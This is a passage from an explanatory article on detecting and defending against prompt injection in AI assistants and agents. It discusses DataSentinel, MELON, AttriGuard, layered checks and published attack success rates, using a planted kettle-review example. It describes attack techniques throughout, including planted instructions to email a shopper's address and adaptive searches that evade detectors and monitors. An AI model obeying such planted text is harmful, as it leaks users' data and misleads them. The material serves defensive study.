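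How much this helps depends on whether the attacker has to make every attempt on the live system. If the rival seller can run the same checker on his own computer, he can make the 33 attempts there and post only the review that works. He can also reuse that review on other products, so he needs the extra attempts only once.

Willison accepts that a defence that works 95% of the time may be enough for some applications, and suggests having a person approve especially dangerous actions. A shop might reasonably tolerate an unfair kettle summary now and then, because the shopper can still read the reviews. The same failure rate is harder to accept in an agent that can send money from the user's account, because one successful attack may lose the user more money than the attacker spent on all the failed ones.

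## Hidden tests that compare a model's behaviour in two settings

Willison doubted that one language model could reliably guard another by judging its input. Some later defences instead have a model process the data and check whether the data changes what the model does. Known-answer detection gives the model a small task with a secret answer and looks for that answer in the output. MELON runs an agent with and without the user's request and compares its tool calls. With either method, the shop would only have to check whether a model behaves differently after reading the tenth kettle review, not decide whether the review sounds suspicious.

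### A task with a secret answer

Yohei Nakajima proposed known-answer detection in 2022. It runs before the assistant reads the data:

1. Pick a random string that the attacker doesn't know, such as seven letters.
2. Write an instruction to repeat the string once and ignore the text that follows, and put the data after it.
3. Give the result to a detector model.
4. If the string appears in the output, pass the data to the assistant. If it is missing, flag the data as contaminated.

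If *g* is the detector, *d* the instruction and *k* the secret string, the method flags the data *x* whenever *g*(*d* ‖ *x*) does not contain *k*.

The shop could run this test on each of the ten kettle reviews. The detector should return the string after reading an honest review. When it reads the tenth, it may instead follow the rival seller's instructions, call the kettle useless and leave out the string.

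*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared known-answer detection with asking a model directly whether a text contained injected instructions. Both methods used Mistral 7B, a small open model. The direct question flagged 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of text, while known-answer detection flagged 1% to 10%. Known-answer detection also missed up to 21% of the attacks produced by NeuralExec, a program that optimises planted text.

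The detector misses an attack when it ignores the planted instructions and returns the string as asked, so a model that resists prompt injection well is a poor detector.

### Training the detector to be easily misled

DataSentinel uses the same test but trains the detector to follow planted instructions more readily than an ordinary model would. In each round of training, a simulated attacker searches for text that makes the assistant's model do the injected task while the current detector still returns the secret string. The detector then learns to omit the string when the data contains that text and to return it when the data is clean.

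Let *L*(*x*) measure how unlikely the detector is to return the string after reading *x*:

*L*(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*k*ᵢ | *d*, *x*, *k*₁, …, *k*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens of *k*.

Training adjusts the detector to make

β · (average *L* over clean data) − (average *L* over contaminated data)

as small as possible. A larger β puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1. The attacker wants *L* to be low for contaminated data and the detector wants it to be high, so this is a minimax problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises. Nobody can solve it exactly for a language model. Liu and colleagues alternate between the two sides for three rounds and simplify the attacker's part, which makes the simulated attacker weaker in one respect. In another respect it is stronger than a real one, because it knows the secret string.

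They trained the detector on 500 summarisation tasks and tested it against nine existing attacks on seven kinds of task, including spam detection and grammar correction. It raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts and missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts for each attack. If one document in 10,000 were contaminated, even that false alarm rate would produce about 14 false alarms for every correct one, but most of the detectors in the earlier comparison would do far worse.

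Training took about three hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $0.90. Each check took 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the assistant's own work. A detector with one billion parameters did almost as well and took 0.7 seconds per check.

Liu and colleagues also designed attacks against the detector. The table shows how many of the optimised attacks each version of the detector missed when the injected task was sentiment analysis. The middle column gives results for a detector they trained without a simulated attacker.

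| Target task | Ordinary known-answer detection | Trained without an attacker | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate speech detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |

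The simulated attacker clearly helped, except when both tasks were sentiment analysis. In that case the attacker needs no instruction, because misleading data alone can change the answer. For the same reason, a false kettle review that contains no instruction will probably pass.

Harmless instructions, such as a buyer's advice to descale the kettle, can also set off the detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history.

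### Running the agent twice

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, apply a similar idea to agents. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. If planted instructions have taken over, it depends mostly on the data:

*P*(action | request, earlier actions, data) ≈ *P*(action | data).

MELON therefore takes the request away and checks whether the action stays the same:

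1. The agent reads the user's request and everything its tools have returned, then proposes its next tool calls.
2. In a second, "masked" run, the same model reads the same tool results with a neutral request in place of the user's. The neutral request might ask for a summary and invite the model to follow any instructions in the text.
3. MELON records the tool calls from the masked run without carrying them out.
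4. It compares each call that the agent proposed with all the recorded ones. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to read the reviews of a kettle and put the kettle in the basket if most buyers like it. The tenth review contains instructions to email the shopper's home address to a rival seller, and the assistant follows them.

| Tool call | Real run | Masked run | Result |
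|---|---|---|---|
| Put the kettle in the basket | Yes | No | No match |
| Email the address to the rival | Yes | Yes | Alarm |

Nothing in the masked run calls for putting anything in the basket, since only the shopper asked for that. The email comes from the review, which both runs contain. MELON stops the whole agent at this point, so the shopper may have to finish the purchase by hand.

If the assistant had ignored the planted instructions, the email would have appeared only in the masked run and MELON would have raised no alarm. Many planted instructions fail in the real run, and stopping the agent for those would interrupt the user's task for no benefit, so MELON doesn't flag every tool call in the masked run.

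The two runs can also reach the injected task at different times. The agent may fill the basket first, while the masked run, which has no other task, goes straight to the email. MELON therefore keeps the calls from all earlier steps. It converts a short description of each call into an embedding and counts two calls as matching if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients but not the contents, which can vary between runs.

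The comparison leaves out the text the model writes alongside its tool calls. When Zhu and colleagues included that text, the success rate of one attack on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 17%, because the wording differed between the two runs even when both made the same harmful call.

### What MELON achieved and what it cost

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on *AgentDojo*'s simulated workplaces. The table averages their results over four static attacks.

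| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| o3-mini | None | 57.7% | 46.5% | 15.8% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 50.5% | 36.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 74.9% | 54.7% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 63.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |

The averages don't show how much the results differ between attacks. The most effective attack on GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time without a defence and 1% of the time with MELON.

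*AttriGuard* later repeated the static test with a partly different set of attacks. MELON again did very well on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing average attack success from 16.9% to 0.3%, but on Llama 3.3 70B it only reduced the rate from 15.5% to 10.5%. MELON's protection on Llama therefore depended heavily on the attacks and test conditions, even when the attacks weren't adapted to it.

The defence also made agents less useful. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks rather than errors. Anyone who can edit the list can indeed control the agent, but the user still doesn't get the work done. MELON cannot distinguish instructions the user chose to delegate from ones an attacker planted, because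 it has no record of that choice. When there was no attack, repeating the user's request after the data raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 68.0% to 76.3%.

The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it can run alongside the real one, so the increase in time may be smaller. In *AttriGuard*'s measurements, the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 16.6 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 29.5 seconds on Llama.

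Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attacker aimed to influence the agent's text, for example to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect these attacks. It would also miss the original kettle attack, which involves no tool call.

### When planted text behaves differently in the test

Both methods assume that planted text has the same effect in the test as in real use. Suppose a text takes over the assistant with probability *r* and reveals itself in the test with probability *t*. If the two events are independent, the attack succeeds undetected with probability

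*r*(1 − *t*).

A text that works 90% of the time in both settings gets through 9% of the time. A text that works 60% of the time in real use but in only 10% of tests gets through 54% of the time, even though it is the weaker attack on an undefended assistant. Static tests contain few texts like the second because their writers wanted them to work everywhere, but an adaptive attacker has good reason to look for one.

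Liu and colleagues had already found that the assumption can fail when the same model does both jobs. Text that doesn't mislead the model in the test can still do harm in use. They used two models trained to resist injections, StruQ and SecAlign, each as its own detector. The detectors missed 99% and 95% of optimised attacks, respectively, and 5% and 4% of the missed attacks made the same model do the injected task. The missed attacks also reduced accuracy on the user's task, from 65% to 45% for StruQ and from 70% to 50% for SecAlign. Liu and colleagues explain that a model's reaction to planted text depends on the instruction that comes with it, which necessarily differs between the test and real use.

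DataSentinel and MELON were among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. They tested DataSentinel with spam detection as the target task and sentiment analysis as the injected task, and then swapped the two. Their reinforcement learning attack got past the detector in every case, and the assistant did the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Liu and colleagues had reported that DataSentinel missed only 1% of their own optimised attacks on spam detection, so its known weakness when both tasks are the same can't fully explain the gap between the two papers.

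Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. It happened to find texts that produced the harmful tool call in the real run but not in the masked one. Keeping MELON's neutral request secret would therefore have protected it very little. With full knowledge of MELON, the search succeeded 95% of the time. Participants in the human competition produced another 69 successful injections against MELON.

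DataSentinel also did poorly against static attacks on agents. In *AttriGuard*'s test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced average attack success only from 16.9% to 14.0%. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that imitate messages from the user. The detector was trained on short summarisation tasks, and emails and tool results may have been too different from these.

### Detectors that have to obey the attacker

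Another problem with known-answer detection is that its detector reveals an attack by following the planted text's instructions, which gives that text some control over the evidence for the verdict.

In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) analysed the whole family of known-answer schemes. Their adaptive attack reduced the detection rate to as low as 1.5%, and the assistant carried out the injected task up to 88% of the time. The attack required neither the models' parameters nor an optimisation program, and keeping the string secret did not prevent it. It worked particularly well against detectors like DataSentinel's, because training a detector to obey planted text also gives that text more influence over the result.

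Choudhary and colleagues object to judging a system by its output without examining how it produced that output. They compare known-answer detection with *k*-anonymity, an older privacy method that makes each record in a published table look like several others. A table can meet this condition and still expose people if an attacker has other information about them. Similarly, a detector can return the correct string for the wrong reason.

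MELON depends on obedience too, since the masked run exposes an injection only if the model follows it there. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe their defence as provable. Their guarantee covers a version with *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral request, which raises an alarm if the average similarity to the real run exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected similarity for a contaminated input is μ, and μ is above θ, the chance of missing the attack is at most

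exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²).

For μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, this gives about 0.03%. (Zhu and colleagues give 0.018%, which doesn't match their formula.) But the attacker can influence μ. If a planted text lowers it to 0.3, the same inequality implies that 100 masked runs will miss the attack at least 99.9% of the time. As in a vote over altered copies of a prompt, repetition makes the more likely outcome even more likely. This much repetition would also require 100 extra model runs at every step.

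### Keeping the request and weakening the data

AttriGuard reverses MELON's comparison. Its second run keeps the user's request but makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data, then checks whether the model still proposes each tool call. Calls that depended on planted instructions should disappear, leaving those the user wanted.

A language model rewrites the data for the second run. It turns anything that looks like program code or a tool call into ordinary prose, and changes text that addresses the reader directly into a description of what the text says. The strictest setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The second run receives the agent's actual history of actions, so small differences in planning don't build up from step to step.

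In the basket example, the call that adds the kettle should survive because the shopper asked for it. The email call should disappear because the rewritten review only reports that somebody wants an email. If the same tool appears in both runs with different details, another language model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. AttriGuard blocks only the calls that fail and lets the agent continue. The agent works from the original data, so a poor rewrite doesn't corrupt a name or amount it needs.

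AttriGuard stopped every static attack in its developers' *AgentDojo* tests. The developers then used full knowledge of each defence to run an adaptive search for attacks on 61 cases. The table gives attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Static attacks | Up to 200 attempts | Up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
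| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

MELON, which had been perfect on the static attacks, did worse than PIGuard in the adaptive tests. AttriGuard's 6.6% represents four successful attacks in only 61 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 9.8% of cases with up to 200 attempts. The adaptive tests used the strictest rewriting and the main static tests used a milder setting, so their results describe different configurations. AttriGuard's developers state that it is not provably robust.

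AttriGuard relies on the rewriting to remove the data's influence over the agent's actions. With the mildest rewriting, one static attack still succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini. As with PromptArmor, an attacker can also try to mislead the model that does the rewriting. An agent with AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended one. Its developers excluded two cases that MELON had trouble with: attacks that work only through text, and tasks in which the user leaves a decision entirely to outside content.

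*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses planted text that has no effect until several steps after the agent reads it. Each time a tool returns something, the defence replays the agent's decision with the user's request or the data replaced, and combines the results over several steps. If an action seems to depend on planted instructions, the defence removes those instructions and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in *AgentDojo* tests with three families of attack and three models. The agents completed an average of 76.1% of user tasks under attack, and the false positive rate was between 2% and 5%. The paper also describes CausalArmor, a related defence that removes parts of the context to find which ones influence the agent most.

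*ActGuard* (2026) predicts which tools the agent could reasonably use next. If the agent chooses an unexpected tool, the defence searches the data for whatever prompted the choice. If the tool is expected, the defence traces where details such as an address or a link came from, because an attacker may change only those. In the basket example, the rival might have the assistant add his own kettle instead of the one the shopper wanted. The shopper did ask for a kettle to be added to the basket, so only the choice of product would reveal the attack.

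## Combining several checks

Every defence described so far misses some attacks, so the shop might run several and withhold anything that any of them flags. For example, a detector could read the ten kettle reviews and a second model could check the finished summary. The added safety depends mainly on whether the checks miss the same attacks.

### How misses combine

Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If every check misses the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the operator has paid for two extra checks that catch nothing the first one missed.

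Checks can overlap heavily even when different people built them, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 90% of attacks contain blatant instructions, which each check misses 1% of the time. The other 10% are false reviews without instructions, which each check misses 91% of the time. Each check then misses 10% of attacks overall, and the share that gets past all three is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 7.5%.

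That is 75 times the 0.1% that simple multiplication gives, although the misses are independent within each kind of attack. Correlated failure among voters has the same effect on a majority vote.

These figures describe attacks whose writers ignored the checks. A rival seller who can test his reviews against the checks will discard those that are stopped and post one that passes all three. Even if the misses are independent and only one text in 1,000 gets through, trying 1,000 texts gives him a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The shop then receives only attacks that all three checks miss, so the 0.1% figure no longer applies. Willison's objection that attackers look for the remaining 1% therefore applies to combined checks as well as to a single one.

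The rival needs fewer attempts if he can see which check stopped him. If he learns only that he failed, he needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If he can get past the checks one at a time, at about ten attempts each, he may need only 30, provided that satisfying one check doesn't make the text fail another. So the shop has good reason not to reveal which check raised an alarm.

### How false alarms add up

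More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless summaries, and any alarm is enough to withhold a summary, the shop withholds up to 3% of them. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%.

In the earlier example of 100,000 summaries a day, ten of them manipulated, a single check catches nine of the ten and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Three checks catch almost all ten if their misses are independent, but they raise about 2,970 false alarms. The two extra checks therefore catch about one more attack a day but add nearly 2,000 false alarms.

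The shop can change this balance by requiring more than one alarm. The table assumes that all errors are independent.

| When the shop withholds a summary | Attacks missed | Harmless summaries withheld | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only check raises an alarm | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Any of three checks does | 0.1% | 2.97% | 2,970 |
| At least two of three do | 2.8% | 0.03% | 30 |
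| All three do | 27.1% | 0.0001% | about one every ten days |

Requiring alarms from two of the three checks looks much better than relying on one check, since it reduces both kinds of error. But an attacker then needs to fool only two of the three to get through. If the checks always agree, every rule in the table gives the same error rates as a single check, 10% and 1%.

Combined checks catch more attacks when they miss different ones, and raise fewer false alarms when they wrongly flag the same harmless texts. A developer has little control over either, and has to test the whole combination on both attacks and harmless inputs to find out how it behaves.

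### Campaigns of up to 500 rounds

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The target was an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's safety filters turned off and three secrets in its system prompt, including an access token. A second copy of Gemini generated ten attacks per round and adapted later attacks based on the assistant's responses.

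A program scored each response from 0 to 1. Each complete secret added 0.30, the assistant's name added 0.10, and each run of at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt added 0.05. A campaign normally ended when an attack scored at least 0.9 or after 500 rounds. Without any defence, the attacker reached the maximum score by round 9. The table shows the other eight configurations.

| Defence | Round in which an attack first scored 0.9 or more |
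|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a model-based classifier on the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's input | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

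The configuration that broke first had two layers, pattern rules and a classifier. Both examined the attacker's text, and by round 39 the attacker had found wording that got past both and made the assistant reveal its secrets.

Campaign length made a large difference. The highest score against security rules at both ends of the prompt was 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so the early rounds gave little warning. Nasr and colleagues limited their automated search to 800 attacks. At ten attacks per round, that limit would have broken only two of the five defences that eventually failed. However, the study reports only one campaign for each of these five, so the order in which they broke may be partly due to chance.

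Combining the defences helped even without the output filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the highest score was 0.10. A complete secret in its literal form would have scored 0.30, so no attack extracted one. Each of the five defences had failed on its own within 2,770 attacks. Still, scores had jumped suddenly in the other campaigns, so the low maximum here doesn't show that another 5,000 attacks would be harmless.

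The researchers also attacked three undefended models with their normal safety settings on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them too, but the attacker needed 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Claude may resist such attacks better, or it may have been a weaker attacker, since each model wrote the attacks against itself.

### Searching the output for known secrets

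The output filter is ordinary code that uses string comparison to block any response containing part of the system prompt. The code doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks, so an attacker who persuades the model to reveal a secret can't use persuasion to disable the filter. Filtering outputs is also easier than filtering inputs, because there are countless ways to ask for a secret but only a few secrets to look for.

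The researchers also ran three campaigns of 500 rounds each against the filter alone and three against all the defences combined, and found no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each configuration.

Swept AI has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that most defences fail without outside verification. The company sells tools for testing and supervising AI systems, and the paper recommends that operators use such tools before they expose an assistant to the public.

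The more serious problem is that the filter and the scoring program both look for literal strings. A response could score above zero only if it contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words from the system prompt. The filter blocks that kind of text, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter could have let it through and the scoring program would have counted no leak. The paper acknowledges this and also describes attacks that revealed something about a secret through changes in the model's refusals, without the secret appearing in a response.

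The study didn't test harmless requests either. A filter that blocks passages from the system prompt could also block answers in which the assistant gives its own name or explains a rule in the developer's words. A developer can reduce such false alarms by having the filter look only for the secrets themselves, which are unlikely to appear in an ordinary answer.

A developer can often avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the prompt. If a separate program holds the access token and performs the operation that needs it, the model has no token to reveal. The paper recommends this too.

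### What fixed rules can protect

A fixed rule can protect anything a developer can specify exactly in advance, which includes permitted actions as well as known secrets. For example, the shop's code could allow the assistant to email only the shopper's own address, or require the shopper's approval for purchases above a certain price.

Some designs apply such rules throughout an agent's work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control with fixed rules to block injections planted in an agent's data. Information flow control tracks where information came from and limits what untrusted information may influence.

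A rule of this kind is likely to add more protection to a stack than another text detector, because it fails for different reasons. The rival can reword his review until a detector passes it, but rewording won't add his address to the shop's list. The rule won't stop an attack if the developer allowed too much or the attack needs only permitted actions.

No such list covers the original kettle attack, which only changes what the summary says. The shop could block the word "useless", but honest buyers may use it to describe a bad kettle. The rival could also make the same point in other words. A model still has to judge whether the summary is fair, and the reviews can mislead that model.

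### Web agents and shared blind spots

Checks that lack the same piece of information will tend to fail together. For example, each web page that Zhang and colleagues built for their tests has a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in, but its button leads to a page or download that the attacker controls. The destination is in the page's code and doesn't appear in a screenshot, so several detectors that look only at screenshots would all lack the detail that reveals the attack.

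The researchers tested two kinds of agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One receives only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and input fields. The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful action, first with fixed pages and then with pages adapted to the defence.

| Defence | What it does | Screenshot agent | Agent with page elements |
|---|---|---|---|
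| None | | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| WARD-2B | Classifies the page from the user's task, a screenshot and the page's code | 91.5%, 96.1% | 87.0%, 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Looks for unusual screenshots and phrases that call for action | 24.3%, 78.3% | 15.9%, 80.6% |
| DeAction | Compares each proposed action with the user's task | 60.9%, 88.3% | 70.4%, 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Puts examples of cautious behaviour in the agent's prompt | 36.9%, 69.8% | 90.9%, 95.2% |

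Three simpler detectors raised no alarm on any of the fixed pages they examined, so combining them would not have protected the agent. A detector's score can also depend heavily on the kind of attack. WARD-2B stopped every harmful action in tests on an older collection of pop-ups, which stated their purpose openly, but almost none in tests on the new pages.

SnapGuard did well on fixed pages partly because the test screenshots for the agent with page elements had uniform borders, which made most of the pages look simple enough to trigger an alarm. This protection largely disappeared once the attacker could see SnapGuard's measurements and adjust the pages.

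Zhang and colleagues tested the defences one at a time, so their figures don't show how the defences would perform together. On the screenshot agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time against SnapGuard, 88.3% against DeAction and 69.8% against In-Context Defense. Multiplying these rates gives a rough combined success rate of 48%, if we make the favourable assumption that the outcomes are independent. The three most effective defences would then stop only about half of the attacks. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the attacker would need one page that defeats all three.

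The three defences have partly different weaknesses. DeAction stopped more attacks that asked the agent to grant a permission, while In-Context Defense stopped more that asked the agent to enter login details. Combining these two might therefore protect better than either alone, but the combination would need testing against an attacker who adapts to both.

DeAction would also add many false alarms to the stack. In 60 runs on harmless pages, half of them with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised alarms in 43 runs with the agent that receives page elements and in five with the screenshot agent. The other detectors raised none.

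The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack success rate on the fixed pages fell to zero for both agents, but the share of harmless pop-ups the detector flagged rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A stack that included it would flag at least as many harmless pop-ups, however accurate the other checks were.

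### A layered pipeline for group statements

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests several layers of defence together on a task similar to summarising reviews. A language model reads a small group's opinions on a policy question and writes a statement of what the group agrees on. The opinions came from a 2023 UK experiment with groups of about five people. In each attack, planted text replaced one of the opinions.

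The main measure is the misalignment rate, the share of statements whose overall stance (agree, disagree or ambiguous) changed under attack. It also counts changes that the attacker didn't want, so it differs from an attack success rate. The pipeline has three layers:

1. A detector removes any opinion that it considers an attack.
2. A classifier labels each remaining opinion as for, against or ambiguous, and a language model reduces its reasons to bullet points. The model that writes the statement no longer reads the original wording.
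3. Training teaches the writing model to count the stances and work out the majority before it writes the statement.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as each layer is added.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

The detector flagged 99.3% of the known injections and none of the genuine opinions, yet the misalignment rate of the statements fell by only about ten percentage points, to 47.7%. The 0.7% of attacks it missed can account for at most 0.7 points of that. Most of the remaining misalignment must have had another cause, most likely that the writing model was bad at identifying the majority view. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models count stances poorly, and the largest improvement came from training the model to count them.

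Even without an attack, the pipeline's statement took a different stance from the undefended model's in about 15% of cases. Some of the 20.2% measured under attack may therefore come from the pipeline rather than the attacker.

Giving the model a calculator instead of the extra training lowered the rate only to 29.6%, even though counting is well suited to fixed code. This is possibly because the model still had to decide when to use the tool and turn the result into a statement. A shop could use a similar pipeline to check whether a summary's general verdict matches the majority of reviews. The pipeline would still rely on a classifier to label each review, and it would count a false review with no planted instruction as an ordinary negative opinion.

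The attacks came from a fixed list of readable texts, and nobody adapted them to the pipeline. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that attackers can study any published detector and write text to evade it.

### What developers report for deployed systems

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives the success rates of prompt injections with and without added safeguards. In coding and general computer use, the safeguards are probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. In a web browser, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

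The table compares Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8. Both models reason before they act. In each pair of figures, the first is without the safeguards and the second is with them.

| Setting | Model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 of 40 |
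| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81, 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11, 0 of 129 |

In coding, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third, had at least one success. If an attacker can keep trying, the share of scenarios with a success matters more than the share of attempts that succeed.

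A system can also have a low average attack success rate and still be weak in one scenario. In computer use, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each at a 0.54% success rate would have produced at least one success in about nine of them.

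The number of attempts matters for older models too. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat's later article *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* cites Anthropic's previous card, in which safeguards reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

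Added safeguards don't always help much. In tests of its browser extension in November 2025, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In newer computer-use tests, adding probes lowered the share of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker succeeded in one more scenario than without them.

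Auto mode did far better in the browser. Anthropic says the mode's two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. This difference is a good reason to expect their failures to overlap less than those of two text detectors, because an attacker can disguise an instruction in a web page, but the resulting action still has to serve the attacker. It doesn't prove independence, though, since a harmful action can also look like a normal part of the user's task.

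The published figures don't show how much each layer contributes. Without safeguards, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with one in auto mode. The two layers together therefore let through about one in 400 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Two independent layers that each miss 5% would produce this result, but so would one very good layer and one useless one. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would have to report the success rate with each layer alone, but its browser table omits the probes-only configuration.

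The zero result for Opus 5 also has a margin of error. Even if attackers could break 2.3% of such environments within ten attempts, a test of 129 environments would still find no successful attacks about one time in 20. The browser test allowed only ten attempts per environment, compared with 200 per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, so more attempts might reveal more weaknesses. Anthropic describes attackers refining their attacks against the model, but doesn't describe them doing so against auto mode itself. In the coding test, the attacker trained on earlier models and then used the same methods on the new ones. The company argues that its tests still make attacks easier than they would be in practice, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack and risk detection with every attempt.

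The Decoder reported these results under the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because, according to VentureBeat, the card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. By the standards of Nasr and colleagues, this is a static test.

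A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan allows some comparison between companies. Anthropic reports that a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

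Anthropic's tables for Opus 5 don't show how often auto mode's two layers block harmless actions. Anthropic does acknowledge false positives in its separate defences against misuse in cyberattacks. In the card for Opus 5.5, it says it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positive rate.
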